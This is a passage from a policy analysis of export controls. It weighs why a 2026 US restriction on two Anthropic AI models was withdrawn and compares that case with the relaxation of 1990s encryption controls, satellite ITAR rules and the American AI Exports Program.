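Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a change in risk. On 26 June he wrote that the department had assessed "diversion risks" and that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. On 30 June he withdrew the controls after an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by both models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "now" suggests the risk had fallen since 12 June, but he didn't say what had reduced it.

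The phrase is weaker evidence of Lutnick's motives than it seems. The order's legal basis under section 744.22 was an unacceptable risk of diversion, so any orderly withdrawal had to state that the risk had become acceptable. He would have used much the same words if the classifier or Anthropic's promises had persuaded him, or if his staff had decided that the original report was less alarming than they first thought.

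Anthropic's promises were part of the settlement. In his 30 June letter, Lutnick listed them, including one to tell the government about malicious activity, and reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if the company did not keep them. The new classifier is also well documented, but the claim that it ended the order is an inference from the timing and from Anthropic's description of the repair as joint work. Wingrove and Metz, Axios and Fox Business all reported that it was unclear which steps had satisfied the government.

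Anthropic built the classifier for Fable 5, and the model returned the day after the company announced the repair, so the two are probably connected. The classifier can't explain the permission of 26 June, because that concerned Mythos 5, which lacks many of Fable 5's safeguards. For Mythos 5, the visible change was in who received the model. Officials first approved a list of American organizations, and Anthropic continued to consult officials about further recipients after the license requirement ended.

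Other explanations have less direct support. Rozenshtein said on 15 June that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Lutnick and his spokesman both mentioned American leadership in AI when announcing the relaxations, which fits that view, though officials say the same about most AI policies. The lawsuit may have added pressure, since the department withdrew the order a week after Legion filed and so avoided defending a new legal theory in court. But daily talks had begun before Legion sued, and neither Lutnick nor Kessler is known to have cited the case. Some observers attribute both the order and its withdrawal to the administration's wider quarrel with Anthropic.

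## How the United States gave up most encryption controls, 1992 to 2000

Officials' motives are easier to study for encryption than in the Anthropic case, because the US government published the terms each time it relaxed its encryption controls, and several of the people involved have since explained what they think happened. In 1992 an American company could not generally export a product with strong encryption. By the end of 2000 it could sell one to almost any private customer outside seven countries that the United States regarded as supporters of terrorism.

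For most of this period, officials accepted that encryption would spread and tried to preserve their ability to read encrypted data. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States. But the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explained that few companies wanted to pay for two versions of a product, so the export limit also influenced what they sold to Americans.

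### What a longer key buys

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret key, which is a string of ones and zeros called bits. An attacker who lacks the key can try every possible one, and if the method has no other weakness, each added bit doubles the time this takes. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted in 1977, has a 56-bit key, so finding it takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long as finding a 40-bit key.

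In January 1997 somebody broke a 40-bit key in 3.5 hours. At the same speed, a search for a 56-bit key would have taken about 26 years, but attackers with more computing power broke DES, which used 56-bit keys, later that year. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed that it could break 56-bit keys with equipment that cost less than $250,000. In early 1999 a network of nearly 100,000 personal computers found a 56-bit key in 22 hours and 15 minutes. The Congressional Research Service combines these last two events and dates both to July 1998, but the journalist Chalmers places the faster attack at the following RSA Conference, a computer security event.

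The table applies the speed of the 1999 attack to other key lengths that mattered in the dispute. Actual times vary because an attacker may find the right key early.

| Key length | Where it mattered | Possible keys | Time at the speed of the 1999 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | General export limit from 1992 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.2 seconds |
| 56 bits | DES | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 22 hours 15 minutes |
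| 64 bits | International limit for mass-market products, 1998 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 237 days |
| 80 bits | Clipper chip, 1993 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 43,000 years |
| 128 bits | What many customers wanted by 1998 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ years |

Short keys were less useful to the intelligence agencies than these figures suggest. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has to decide in a fraction of a second whether a message is worth recording. Even weak encryption hinders that decision if enough people use it. Diffie and Landau therefore doubt that a 40-bit limit satisfied either side. In 1992 a personal computer could break such a key in about a month, which was too soon for a company that wanted to protect its product plans.

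### The 40-bit arrangement and the Clipper chip

The first relaxation was a 1992 deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Products with keys of up to 40 bits could get quick export approval if they used one of two algorithms, both RSA trade secrets. In return, the government steered exporters towards encryption it could break. Banks and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies could get stronger products.

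That same year AT&T announced a telephone that encrypted calls with DES. According to the National Research Council, the government made its next proposal partly to head off a mass market for such phones, which would have obstructed wiretaps. President Clinton announced the proposal on 16 April 1993. The *White House press release on encryption policy* (1993) called it a "voluntary program". Its main component was the Clipper chip, which manufacturers could build into telephones.

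The chip encrypted calls with Skipjack, a secret NSA algorithm with an 80-bit key. The government kept a copy of each chip's own key in two halves, one at the Treasury Department and the other at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Investigators with legal authorization could obtain both halves and decrypt a call, using an extra block of data that the chip sent with it. This arrangement, in which someone else stores a copy of the user's key, became known as key escrow.

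Users would have received much stronger encryption in exchange. A panel of outside experts estimated that breaking Skipjack would take 36 years to become as cheap as breaking DES was at the time. The estimate is consistent with Skipjack's key being 24 bits longer, because computing prices that halve every 18 months take 36 years to halve 24 times.

Only two of 320 public comments on the proposal were favorable, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015). The government still adopted the system as a federal standard in February 1994, but few others used it. That June, Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could avoid sending the extra block of data and so keep the strong encryption without giving the government access.

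Kehl and colleagues describe Blaze's discovery as the final blow to Clipper. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, doubt that it was decisive, because the government continued to promote key escrow until 1997. The two views are compatible, since Blaze damaged the Clipper chip's reputation and officials responded by moving key escrow into software.

### Key recovery as the price of export

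Officials now began to use export permission to encourage key escrow. Under draft criteria they discussed with industry in September 1995, a company could export software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved third party held copies of the keys. By 1996 the administration was calling this "key recovery" because "key escrow" had a bad reputation. The new term drew attention to a real benefit for customers, who could recover their keys if they lost them.

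Vice President Al Gore announced a larger offer on 1 October 1996. Six weeks later President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, gave the Justice Department a say in export decisions, and exempted encryption from the usual rules on foreign availability. The Commerce Department's regulations of 30 December allowed companies to export key recovery products of any key length after a single government review.

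Companies without such products could export 56-bit encryption for two years, until the end of 1998, if they submitted a plan for developing key recovery, as the Bureau of Export Administration set out in *Encryption (Section 742.15)*. The government granted permission for six months at a time. A company that sold a 56-bit email program in Germany, for example, had to show twice a year that it was making progress on a version with key recovery. If it didn't, it could lose its permission and have to go back to selling a 40-bit version. After 1998, the 40-bit limit was due to return for every product without key recovery.

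Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and RSA, formed an alliance to develop key recovery, and more than fifty eventually joined. Gore's office took this as a sign that the policy was working, but RSA's chief executive, Jim Bidzos, later told Jarvis and Martin that some members had joined only because they did not want to refuse the government outright. Bidzos had written in September 1997 that key recovery was like giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives.

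The plan also depended on other governments. If American products were the only ones with a key that American officials could obtain, foreign customers could buy products made elsewhere. The United States therefore asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 29 mostly wealthy countries, to endorse key recovery. The OECD's 1997 guidelines said that national policies "may allow" lawful access to keys, but did not require it. In October 1997 the European Commission openly opposed the idea, arguing that people who feared monitoring might stay off the internet.

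In September 1997, FBI Director Louis Freeh told senators that he wanted manufacturers to build key recovery into every encryption product sold in the United States. The administration was not willing to go that far. Vice President Gore said that this was the FBI's view and that the administration's policy had not changed. In 1998, Commerce Secretary William Daley still defended the policy but called its implementation a failure.

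### Exemptions for favored customers in 1998

The administration exempted one group of customers after another from the limits, beginning with banks. In 1997 it allowed the export of home banking software with keys of any length. In July 1998 it announced an exception for financial institutions in 45 countries, which covered the world's 100 largest banks and almost 70 percent of all financial institutions.

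On 16 September 1998, Gore announced wider exemptions (White House, *Press Briefing by the Vice President*, 1998). American companies could now send encryption of any strength to their own subsidiaries almost anywhere. Insurers, health care providers and, with some restrictions, online merchants were treated much like banks. Exporters could sell 56-bit products to everyone else outside the seven excluded countries after a single review, and they no longer had to promise to develop key recovery.

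In return, the government still wanted help with access to messages, but it was less particular about the method. It gave favorable treatment to "recoverable" products, which let someone other than the user get the unscrambled text without storing a key. In July, several software companies had proposed a design of this kind in which a network operator could capture data before encrypting it. Industry also agreed to help law enforcement understand new technology, and the administration backed a technical support center at the FBI.

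Gore's announcement came two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation had shown how cheaply someone could break 56-bit encryption. Diffie and Landau call the change "too little, too late", because customers around the world had come to expect 128-bit keys. They saw no reason to accept shorter keys when longer ones seemed to cost no more to build or use. Privacy groups complained that the exemptions helped large companies and did little for individuals.

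### Wassenaar and France

In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to COCOM, agreed to stop controlling mass-market encryption with keys of up to 64 bits and other encryption with keys of up to 56 bits. But the agreement tightened controls on products above these limits. The members had previously left mass-market encryption software uncontrolled at any strength. Now they were supposed to review exports with longer keys under their own laws, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Encryption Export Controls*.

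The Clinton administration had sought this agreement because it would subject foreign competitors to similar rules. Diffie and Landau call it a coup. But each member kept the right to decide its own cases, and some had never restricted encryption exports. American companies would therefore compete on equal terms only if countries such as Denmark, which had no controls, chose to introduce them.

France seemed a more likely partner. It had some of the strictest encryption rules in Europe, covering domestic use as well as exports. It had also supported the American position on key escrow at the OECD, while Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it. But in 1999 France relaxed its rules, and the American plan lost one of its few foreign supporters. The Congressional Research Service lists France with Canada, Finland, Germany and Taiwan among the governments that loosened or abandoned their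 key recovery laws after the European Commission's report.

Diffie and Landau link the change in Europe to revelations about Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted international communications. A report prepared for the European Parliament in April 1999 described how the network targeted commercial channels, and many Europeans concluded that the United States was spying for its companies. Governments that suspected this had a security reason to encourage strong encryption, regardless of their views on trade. The explanation is plausible for Europe in general, but Diffie and Landau don't show that it was the reason for the French decision.

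### The announcement of September 1999 and the new rules

On 16 September 1999 the Clinton administration gave up limits on key length for most exports. Companies would be able to sell encryption of any strength to private customers outside the seven excluded countries after a single technical review. They would also be able to sell retail products to foreign governments, but would need a license to sell those governments anything else. The administration also removed a deemed-export requirement, so foreign citizens would no longer need a license to work on encryption for American firms in the United States.

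The government no longer asked for anyone's encryption keys. *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999), a statement by the White House press secretary, describes a policy based on a review before sale, reports after export, and government scrutiny of sales to foreign governments, military organizations and countries of concern. The administration also sent Congress a bill that would give the FBI's support center $80 million over four years and let investigators keep their decryption methods secret in court. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, called every part of the package essential. The administration relaxed the controls even though no member of Congress introduced the bill.

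The change relaxed export controls, but officials were reluctant to call it a relaxation. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), Attorney General Janet Reno said in her prepared remarks that the announcement "substantially relaxes export controls". When a reporter asked a few minutes later whether she considered it a relaxation, she answered "No." Hamre said it was a different approach, with simple rules replacing a complicated system in which people made mistakes.

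The Commerce Department missed its December deadline after companies and privacy groups criticized its draft. On 14 January 2000 it issued final rules that were less strict than the draft. They treated software sold online or by mail order as retail and made it easier to export source code, the form of a program that people write and read. They also allowed sales to state-owned telephone companies, as long as the companies did not use non-retail products for services specific to governments.

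In June 2000 the European Union ended controls on encryption exports among its members and to several close partners, which put American sellers at a disadvantage again. The administration then took the last step in relaxing its own controls, announcing a similar change on 17 July and issuing the rules on 19 October. Companies could now sell to governments and private customers in 23 countries, including every member of the European Union, and no longer had to wait 30 days after submitting a product for review.

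### Why the government gave way

No single explanation covers why both key recovery and limits on key length ended. The best evidence on key recovery comes from Jarvis and Martin, who interviewed eleven people involved in the dispute, including former officials from the White House, the Commerce Department and the NSA. Most interviewees thought the main factor was industry's fear of losing foreign customers. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's encryption committee until 1997, said officials were more receptive to industry's arguments than to those about privacy. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, said everyone understood that key recovery could not work if companies did not want it.

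These interviews show that officials took the prospect of lost sales seriously, but not that the losses were real. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former general counsel, recalled that nobody looked closely at industry's claim. He thought customers might have accepted an arrangement in which each country held its own users' keys, but nobody relied on the NSA to assess the market. The interviews are also limited as evidence because Jarvis and Martin approached 55 people and spoke to eleven, more than twenty years after the events, and asked about key escrow rather than the 1999 decision.

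When key recovery failed, the government lost much of its reason for limiting key length. From 1995 to 1998, officials had offered to let companies export products with longer keys if they cooperated on key recovery. Once officials stopped asking for this, the limits still made it somewhat harder for the NSA's targets to get strong encryption, but they no longer helped the government get anything from companies.

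Foreign competition is a weaker explanation for the timing. Researchers at George Washington University counted more than 800 foreign encryption products in June 1999, at least 167 of which used strong encryption, but foreign products had been on sale for years. In its 1999 report on the controls, the Bureau of Export Administration still argued that American products were generally better and that export restrictions did not seriously threaten American dominance. In September, Cohen, Reno and colleagues told the President in *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century* (1999) that the "growing sophistication of foreign encryption products" had made the old balance harder to maintain, but the market can't have changed that much within the year.

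Pressure from Congress better explains the timing. H.R. 850, a bill to free most encryption exports, had 257 co-sponsors, well over half the House of Representatives. Five committees had approved versions of it by 23 July 1999, eight weeks before the administration's announcement. Diffie and Landau conclude that the administration gave in to avoid a law that would have removed its control over the decision. Because the administration changed the regulations itself, it kept the power to reverse the change.

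The threat from Congress was less serious than the number of co-sponsors suggests. The President had promised a veto, and the House would have needed 290 votes to override it if every member voted. The committees had also approved contradictory versions of the bill, and two of them, Armed Services and Intelligence, had rewritten it to give the President more power over exports. Still, as Diffie and Landau point out, a veto would have been awkward for Gore, who was running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley.

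Accounts differ most on how much the court cases mattered. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that encryption source code was protected speech, and the new regulations later helped the government end that case before the Supreme Court could hear it. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, told Jarvis and Martin that the rulings were the main reason key escrow ended. McConnell said that policy papers for senior officials never mentioned the cases. He was closer to the decisions than George was, but he left the committee before the appeals court ruled, so his account is weak evidence about 1999.

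The most surprising change was at the Defense Department. In a prepared statement to Congress on 1 July 1999, Hamre called H.R. 850 "fatally flawed" and warned of severe consequences for national security. Eleven weeks later, he said the defense establishment had written the first draft of the new policy. The next day, McCullagh (1999) asked in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change* why generals and police chiefs had backed down after years of warnings.

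Hamre answered that he had never objected to exports as such. H.R. 850 would have abolished the technical reviews and the reports on where products went, while the administration's policy kept both. The policy also protected the NSA's most valuable targets. Diffie and Landau note that American intelligence mainly targets national communication systems, and the new rules excluded products designed for those systems from the retail category. When a reporter asked why sales to governments still needed a license, Daley mentioned foreign policy and Hamre said, "Because we insisted on it."

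The Defense Department also needed strong encryption for itself. Cohen and colleagues wrote that 95 percent of the department's communications used public circuits or commercial products. Manufacturers had little incentive to build good security into those products if they could not export them, and special versions for the department were too expensive. The department therefore had a direct interest in relaxing the controls, though it had been buying commercial products for years.

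Some observers suspected a payoff. Chalmers wrote that the administration had promised the department $500 million for new surveillance techniques. But Cohen and colleagues say the money was for the department's own network security, including encryption and ways to verify users' identities. Hamre did say that the department would need to develop new tools and that he could not discuss parts of its budget. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the NSA may have turned to covert methods after losing the public argument. A 2010 document from GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, described an aggressive NSA effort over the previous decade to break internet encryption. The timing is consistent with that suggestion, but it doesn't prove that the NSA accepted the new rules because it already had an alternative.

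### The weak encryption that stayed in use

The controls caused a security problem that lasted long after the government had relaxed them. In the 1990s companies had built "export-grade" encryption into software for foreign customers. Most engineers stopped using it once the rules changed, but some browsers and servers could still switch to it. In March 2015 researchers discovered FREAK, an attack that exploited this leftover feature.

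When a browser opens a secure connection, the browser and the website first agree on a method of encryption. An attacker who can interfere with that exchange can make a vulnerable browser accept an export-grade key, even when both sides support much stronger encryption. The FREAK attack used 512-bit keys for RSA, a public-key system. Public-key systems need longer keys for the same protection, and Diffie and Landau estimate that a public key needs about 650 bits to match an ordinary 64-bit key. By 2015 an attacker could break a 512-bit key within hours and then steal passwords and other personal information.

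Kehl and colleagues cite an estimate that FREAK exposed traffic between Android or Apple devices and "hundreds of thousands or millions of websites". The range is too wide to give a useful share of all sites, and it counts vulnerable sites, not attacked ones. In May 2015 researchers found another flaw, Logjam, that also let an attacker downgrade a connection to export-grade keys. The Commerce Department had stopped requiring weak keys fifteen years earlier, but nobody had made companies remove them from their software.

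## Commercial competition as a reason to relax

During the encryption dispute, officials took industry's warnings about lost sales seriously but did not examine them closely. Commercial satellites are a better test of such warnings, because within two decades the United States relaxed its satellite controls, tightened them and relaxed them again, and it commissioned several studies of the effects.

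The competition argument has four premises: domestic companies lose sales because of the control; foreign rivals make those sales instead; the rivals grow stronger as a result; and the country that imposed the control ends up with less influence and security. An exporter that proves it lost a contract because of a slow license has established only the first premise. Lost sales don't support the argument if the control was meant to stop them, as with certain sales to China. The argument concerns customers the government never meant to refuse, such as a Canadian television company.

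### How satellites moved between departments

In 1996 the United States moved commercial communications satellites from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. That year a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed. Engineers from two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, helped the Chinese launch company investigate, and a House committee concluded that the manufacturers had broken export law by doing so without a license. Some members of Congress blamed the looser satellite rules and feared that the advice had improved China's missiles. A 1998 law returned all satellites and their parts to the State Department's list in 1999 and removed the President's power to move them.

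Under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), an American company needed an approved agreement before it could share technical data with a foreign customer, and a Defense Department representative had to attend their meetings unless the customer came from an exempt ally. In early 2013 Congress restored the President's power to return satellites to Commerce's control. Most commercial satellites moved back in November 2014, although the ban on sales to China remained.

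### The sales that companies said they lost

The Commerce Department surveyed 274 space companies and business units in 2007 and received 202 usable replies. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), respondents reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 because of ITAR. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, puts the loss at 17 percent of the industry's foreign sales but only about 1 percent of its total revenue.

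The State Department had denied fewer than 1 percent of license applications in those years. Companies mainly blamed the time the department took to decide, which averaged more than three months for technical agreements. This weakens the case for relaxation, because a government can also shorten delays by hiring more licensing staff.

A larger survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), covered 2009 to 2012. Of 995 exporters, 35 percent reported lost sales, worth between $988 million and $2 billion in total. The range is wide because companies chose from bands of values, which the Bureau then added up. Two organizations each reported losing more than $100 million, and together they account for about a fifth of the lower total. Some of the losses came from confusion about the rules. One company turned down an order for magnets from a Canadian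 satellite supplier because it could not tell whether the magnets needed a license.

These figures come from companies that wanted lighter rules and estimated their own losses. Trade groups' estimates were higher. The Aerospace Industries Association put satellite makers' losses at $20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009, according to SpacePolicyOnline, or roughly $2 billion a year, more than three times the annual average in the 2007 survey. *Export Controls and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Van Atta, Bittmann and colleagues, 2008), a study for the Pentagon, points out that a company can rarely prove it lost a particular sale because of export controls, since customers also weigh price, financing and the product itself.

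Economists have found firmer evidence by comparing companies affected by a control with similar unaffected companies. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers the US government had put on its export blacklists. The suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5 percent relative to what the market would predict, a combined loss of $130 billion in market value. Their revenue and employment also fell, and the study found no sign that the suppliers had replaced the lost customers within three years.

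The policy was meant to cause some of the suppliers' losses, but suppliers also dropped unlisted Chinese customers, apparently because they feared resale to listed companies. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found a similar side effect after the United States restricted exports to Russia in 2014. Affected firms also exported less of other products and sold less to other countries. Controls can therefore reduce exporters' legitimate sales, though the size of this loss for satellite makers is uncertain.

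### Whether foreign rivals won the business

Advocates of relaxation relied heavily on the American share of the satellite market, which fell after 1999 on every measure in the table. The figures in the last row come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, as reported in Satellite Today's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006). Geosynchronous satellites circle the Earth once a day and make up most of the export market.

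| Measure of US share | Source | Before the move to State | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from building satellites | Air Force Research Laboratory | 63% (1996–98) | 42% (2002–06) |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | Air Force Research Laboratory | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) |
| Geosynchronous communications satellites launched | Air Force Research Laboratory | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) |
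| Commercial geosynchronous satellite market | Van Atta and colleagues | 68% (1995–99) | 58% (2000–06) |
| Commercial satellite manufacturing | CSIS | 83% | 50% |

The size of the fall depends on what each analyst counted. In the late 1990s American companies launched many low-orbit satellites for telephone networks such as Iridium, which raised the earlier figures. Counting only geosynchronous satellites shrinks the fall, measured by launches, from 19 percentage points to 10. The revenue figures also include satellites built for governments, which are often not exports. Estimates conflict even for a single year. A study reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* put the American share at 45 percent in 2000, while Satellite Today's *ITAR* (2008) cites an industry association's figure of 61 percent.

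The timing makes it even harder to blame the controls. Manufacturers' revenue is counted in the year of launch, and Hoffner notes that a satellite often takes at least three years to get from order to launch. Most satellites launched between 1999 and 2001 were therefore ordered before the rules changed, yet 11 of the 21 percentage points of decline in revenue share had already occurred by 2001. The telecommunications crash followed, and several American satellite ventures went bankrupt or cancelled their plans.

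Van Atta and colleagues examined individual customers and found only one major buyer, the Canadian operator Telesat, that had permanently left American manufacturers after 1999. Telesat had bought fifteen American satellites, but ordered its next three from the European company Astrium and gave export controls as the reason. The operator Arabsat also blamed ITAR, but it had never bought an American satellite. Operators order few satellites, so market shares swing widely from year to year. By revenue, the American share of the geosynchronous market was 37 percent in 2005 and 75 percent in 2006.

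China is a clearer case of business going to rivals. After the 1999 change, Chinese operators chose European satellites over any subject to American controls, according to The Space Review. But China had never been a large customer, and the 2014 reform was not meant to win back its orders.

The later recovery is the most serious problem for the premise. William Reinsch, the former Commerce official, called the lost business "permanently lost" in Satellite Today's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). Hoffner shows that the American share had begun to return to its earlier level by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, higher than before the controls. Customers placed the orders behind these figures while the State Department still controlled satellites. Hoffner accepts that the share might have been higher without the controls, but they had not shut American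 manufacturers out of the market.

Studies of other goods give mixed evidence on whether other suppliers replace American ones. In 2007 the United States restricted exports of certain dual-use products that might serve China's military. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported these products with firms that had imported products regulators considered restricting but did not. The first group's imports of the restricted products fell by 55 percent across all foreign sources, so suppliers in other countries did not make up for the lost American supply. But Crosignani and colleagues found that blacklisted Chinese companies formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers and that their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more. The two results are compatible because import figures do not include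 purchases from Chinese suppliers.

### Whether the rivals grew stronger

European manufacturers' share of commercial communications satellites launched rose from 9 percent in 1994–98 to 23 percent in 2002–06. Some American companies told the Air Force's researchers that the European Space Agency had paid to develop parts that could replace American ones. In the 2014 survey, 128 organizations said export controls had helped create foreign competitors.

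But Europe had its own reasons to build a space industry. Van Atta and colleagues write that two European manufacturers entered the market aggressively in the mid-1990s, before Congress tightened the rules. Hoffner writes that Europe and China were both developing navigation satellites in the early 2000s for security and employment reasons. The controls may have encouraged these investments, but nobody has separated their effect from the effect of government policies that would have existed anyway.

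The Chinese study is better evidence for this premise. Liu and colleagues found that firms cut off from American products increased their research spending by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent, relative to the comparison group. Chinese suppliers to those firms more than quadrupled their applications related to the restricted products. However, patent applications are a more reliable measure of effort than of ability, and the firms had lost equipment they wanted. A country can do more research after a control is imposed and still have worse technology for several years, which may be all the government imposing the control wanted.

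### From weaker sales to weaker security

In their *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), the Departments of Defense and State argued for moving satellites to looser export controls. Officials learn from license applications who is buying American parts and what they plan to build. If foreign manufacturers avoid American parts, officials lose this information, and the satellites still get built with parts from elsewhere. The departments also thought that lost business weakened the companies the American military relied on.

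Strict rules had also directed officials' attention to the wrong places. When an American satellite went to Russia for launch, the law required government monitoring and a guard for the specially made table that had held it, even after the satellite was on the rocket. Yet the law did not require monitoring when American and Russian engineers discussed how to modify a Russian engine for an American rocket.

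The Departments of Defense and State supported the transfer on condition that Commerce kept adequate controls. They did not conclude that free export would make the country safer. Even ordinary commercial satellites could give a less experienced country its first military communications, or a way to jam other satellites. The departments' argument therefore supports milder controls with some oversight, but not removing controls altogether.

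The claim that companies were weakened is doubtful, at least for large ones. The Air Force Research Laboratory rated 70 percent of the companies it assessed as being at low financial risk and found that the industry's workforce had grown by 22 percent in four years. Foreign customers provided about a tenth of revenue or less. Compliance was a heavier burden for small suppliers. Van Atta and colleagues found that the controls also harmed the military, because some companies avoided Defense Department research money for fear that anything they developed with it would fall under ITAR.

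Van Atta and colleagues doubted that the existing satellite controls had reduced American market share, but they still recommended narrowing them. They saw little security benefit to justify the trouble the controls caused, since customers could get similar satellites elsewhere. Some congressional staff, by contrast, said that the most persuasive argument for the 2014 reform was the threat from "ITAR-free" satellites, which European companies advertised as containing no American parts. The competition argument seems to have helped bring about the reform even though its central claim, that the controls had reduced American market share, was weak.

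### Lost sales and lost trust

American suppliers can lose sales under an export control, but those losses can stop when the control ends. Buyers may also come to believe that the United States might not grant permission next time. That loss of trust can outlast the control, because a manufacturer that has redesigned its product around a European part has little reason to change back.

In the 2014 survey, 257 organizations said that export controls had led foreign customers to design out American products or avoid buying them. One said that customers in allied countries treated it as "the supplier of last choice." The Air Force's researchers reported that a European manufacturer had redesigned a star tracker, a sensor that works out which way a satellite is pointing, to replace American components with French ones. Fleeter, an industry figure, told Satellite Today in 2008 that nobody would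 have developed their own star trackers or radios if the United States had been a more open supplier.

Distrust of this kind does not always drive buyers away. The best-selling ITAR-free satellite turned out to contain American parts whose suppliers had failed to get licenses. Its manufacturer had dropped the whole line by 2013. But the recovery in American market share does not prove that trust recovered, because those figures count only complete satellites. If a French company replaces an American sensor, the American supplier loses business but the American share of satellites stays the same. Van Atta and colleagues found that American component makers had gained foreign market share outside Europe, though their data on components were limited.

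### The program to sell American AI

The Trump administration wants foreign countries to depend on American AI. In July 2025 the President created the American AI Exports Program, under which companies offer allies packages of chips, models and other tools. According to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, selected companies get faster export license reviews, better access to government credit and help from American officials abroad.

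The Commerce Department received 78 applications to its AI export program, three times as many as it had expected (IANS, 2026, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*). In November it chose 33 groups of companies for the program, by then called American SI Exports, for "Super Intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Companies could propose specific foreign deals from 30 November (Sina, 2026, *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案*).

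These numbers show that American companies want the government's help, but they don't measure foreign buyers' demand or how much the program adds. On 11 June 2026, Winter-Levy and Tawil warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* against using the program to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway.

The next day the Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that the government's willingness to withdraw the best models from all foreign users showed that its decision-makers no longer considered the program's strategy relevant. An unnamed industry source said that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer thought that the order might be a one-off and that the program was still worth joining.

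The order soon looked less like an isolated case. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of vetted partners. The government did not impose a license requirement, but the effect on foreign customers outside that group was much the same. The risk analysis firm RANE wrote that the administration's recent limits on AI models risked losing foreign sales to Chinese developers.

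### Reactions abroad to the June order

A satellite already in orbit keeps working if Washington changes its export rules, but customers of a hosted AI model can lose access within a day, as Anthropic's did in June. The research firm Gartner said this was the first time a government had blocked access to an AI model that customers were already using, and that it would probably happen again.

Two days after the order, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, cited it as an example of what can happen when countries rely too heavily on certain models. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said, as quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. The European Union had a more direct grievance, because it had negotiated for weeks over access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest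 U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

Axios also mentions a European plan to reduce dependence on foreign technology, including American AI and cloud services. The order cannot have caused this plan, because the European Commission launched it in early June, before the order. Carney likewise presented his warning as one he would repeat "over and over again." The order gave the Commission and Carney a vivid example for a policy they already favored, rather than changing their minds. That example may matter when they ask taxpayers to fund alternatives.

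None of these accounts reports a cancelled contract or a change in market share. The order lasted less than three weeks and shut out American customers too, so even a fall in Anthropic's revenue would not show that foreign buyers had moved to rivals. Better evidence would be foreign companies paying for a second supplier or governments excluding American models from contracts, which might take months or years to appear. Alcatel began marketing its ITAR-free satellites in 2002, but the industry's statistics did not include revenue from them until the first launch in 2005.

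Buyers who distrust Washington also need another supplier. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told Axios that Chinese models, especially open ones, would make an attractive back-up for some uses. Customers can keep a downloaded copy of an open model whatever either government decides. But he thought no other country was close enough to the United States in data centers or chip production to make the administration reconsider. If he is right, foreign buyers may resent their dependence on American AI for some time without being able to end it, and the loss of trust would not show up in sales figures.

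Chatham House expected allies to welcome the order's withdrawal but considered the government's unpredictability harmful in itself. Direct sales losses ended when Fable 5 returned on 1 July. But because Lutnick could still reimpose the license requirement, a Canadian company that resumed using the model that day could predict no better than before when it might lose access again.

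## Foreign availability and the spread of capability

Lost sales are a cost of an export control. Foreign availability raises a more basic doubt, which is whether the control works at all.

### The legal test

Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) sets four criteria for foreign availability. The item must be available in fact to the country concerned, come from a source outside the United States, exist in enough quantity to make the control ineffective, and be of comparable quality.

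An item is available in fact if the country makes it or can obtain it from a third country. How much must be available depends on the purpose of the control. For a "controlled country" such as China, there must be enough to meet the country's military needs, so that American exports would not add significantly to its military potential. To judge quality, officials compare function, technical approach, performance, service life and anything else relevant to the reason for the control.

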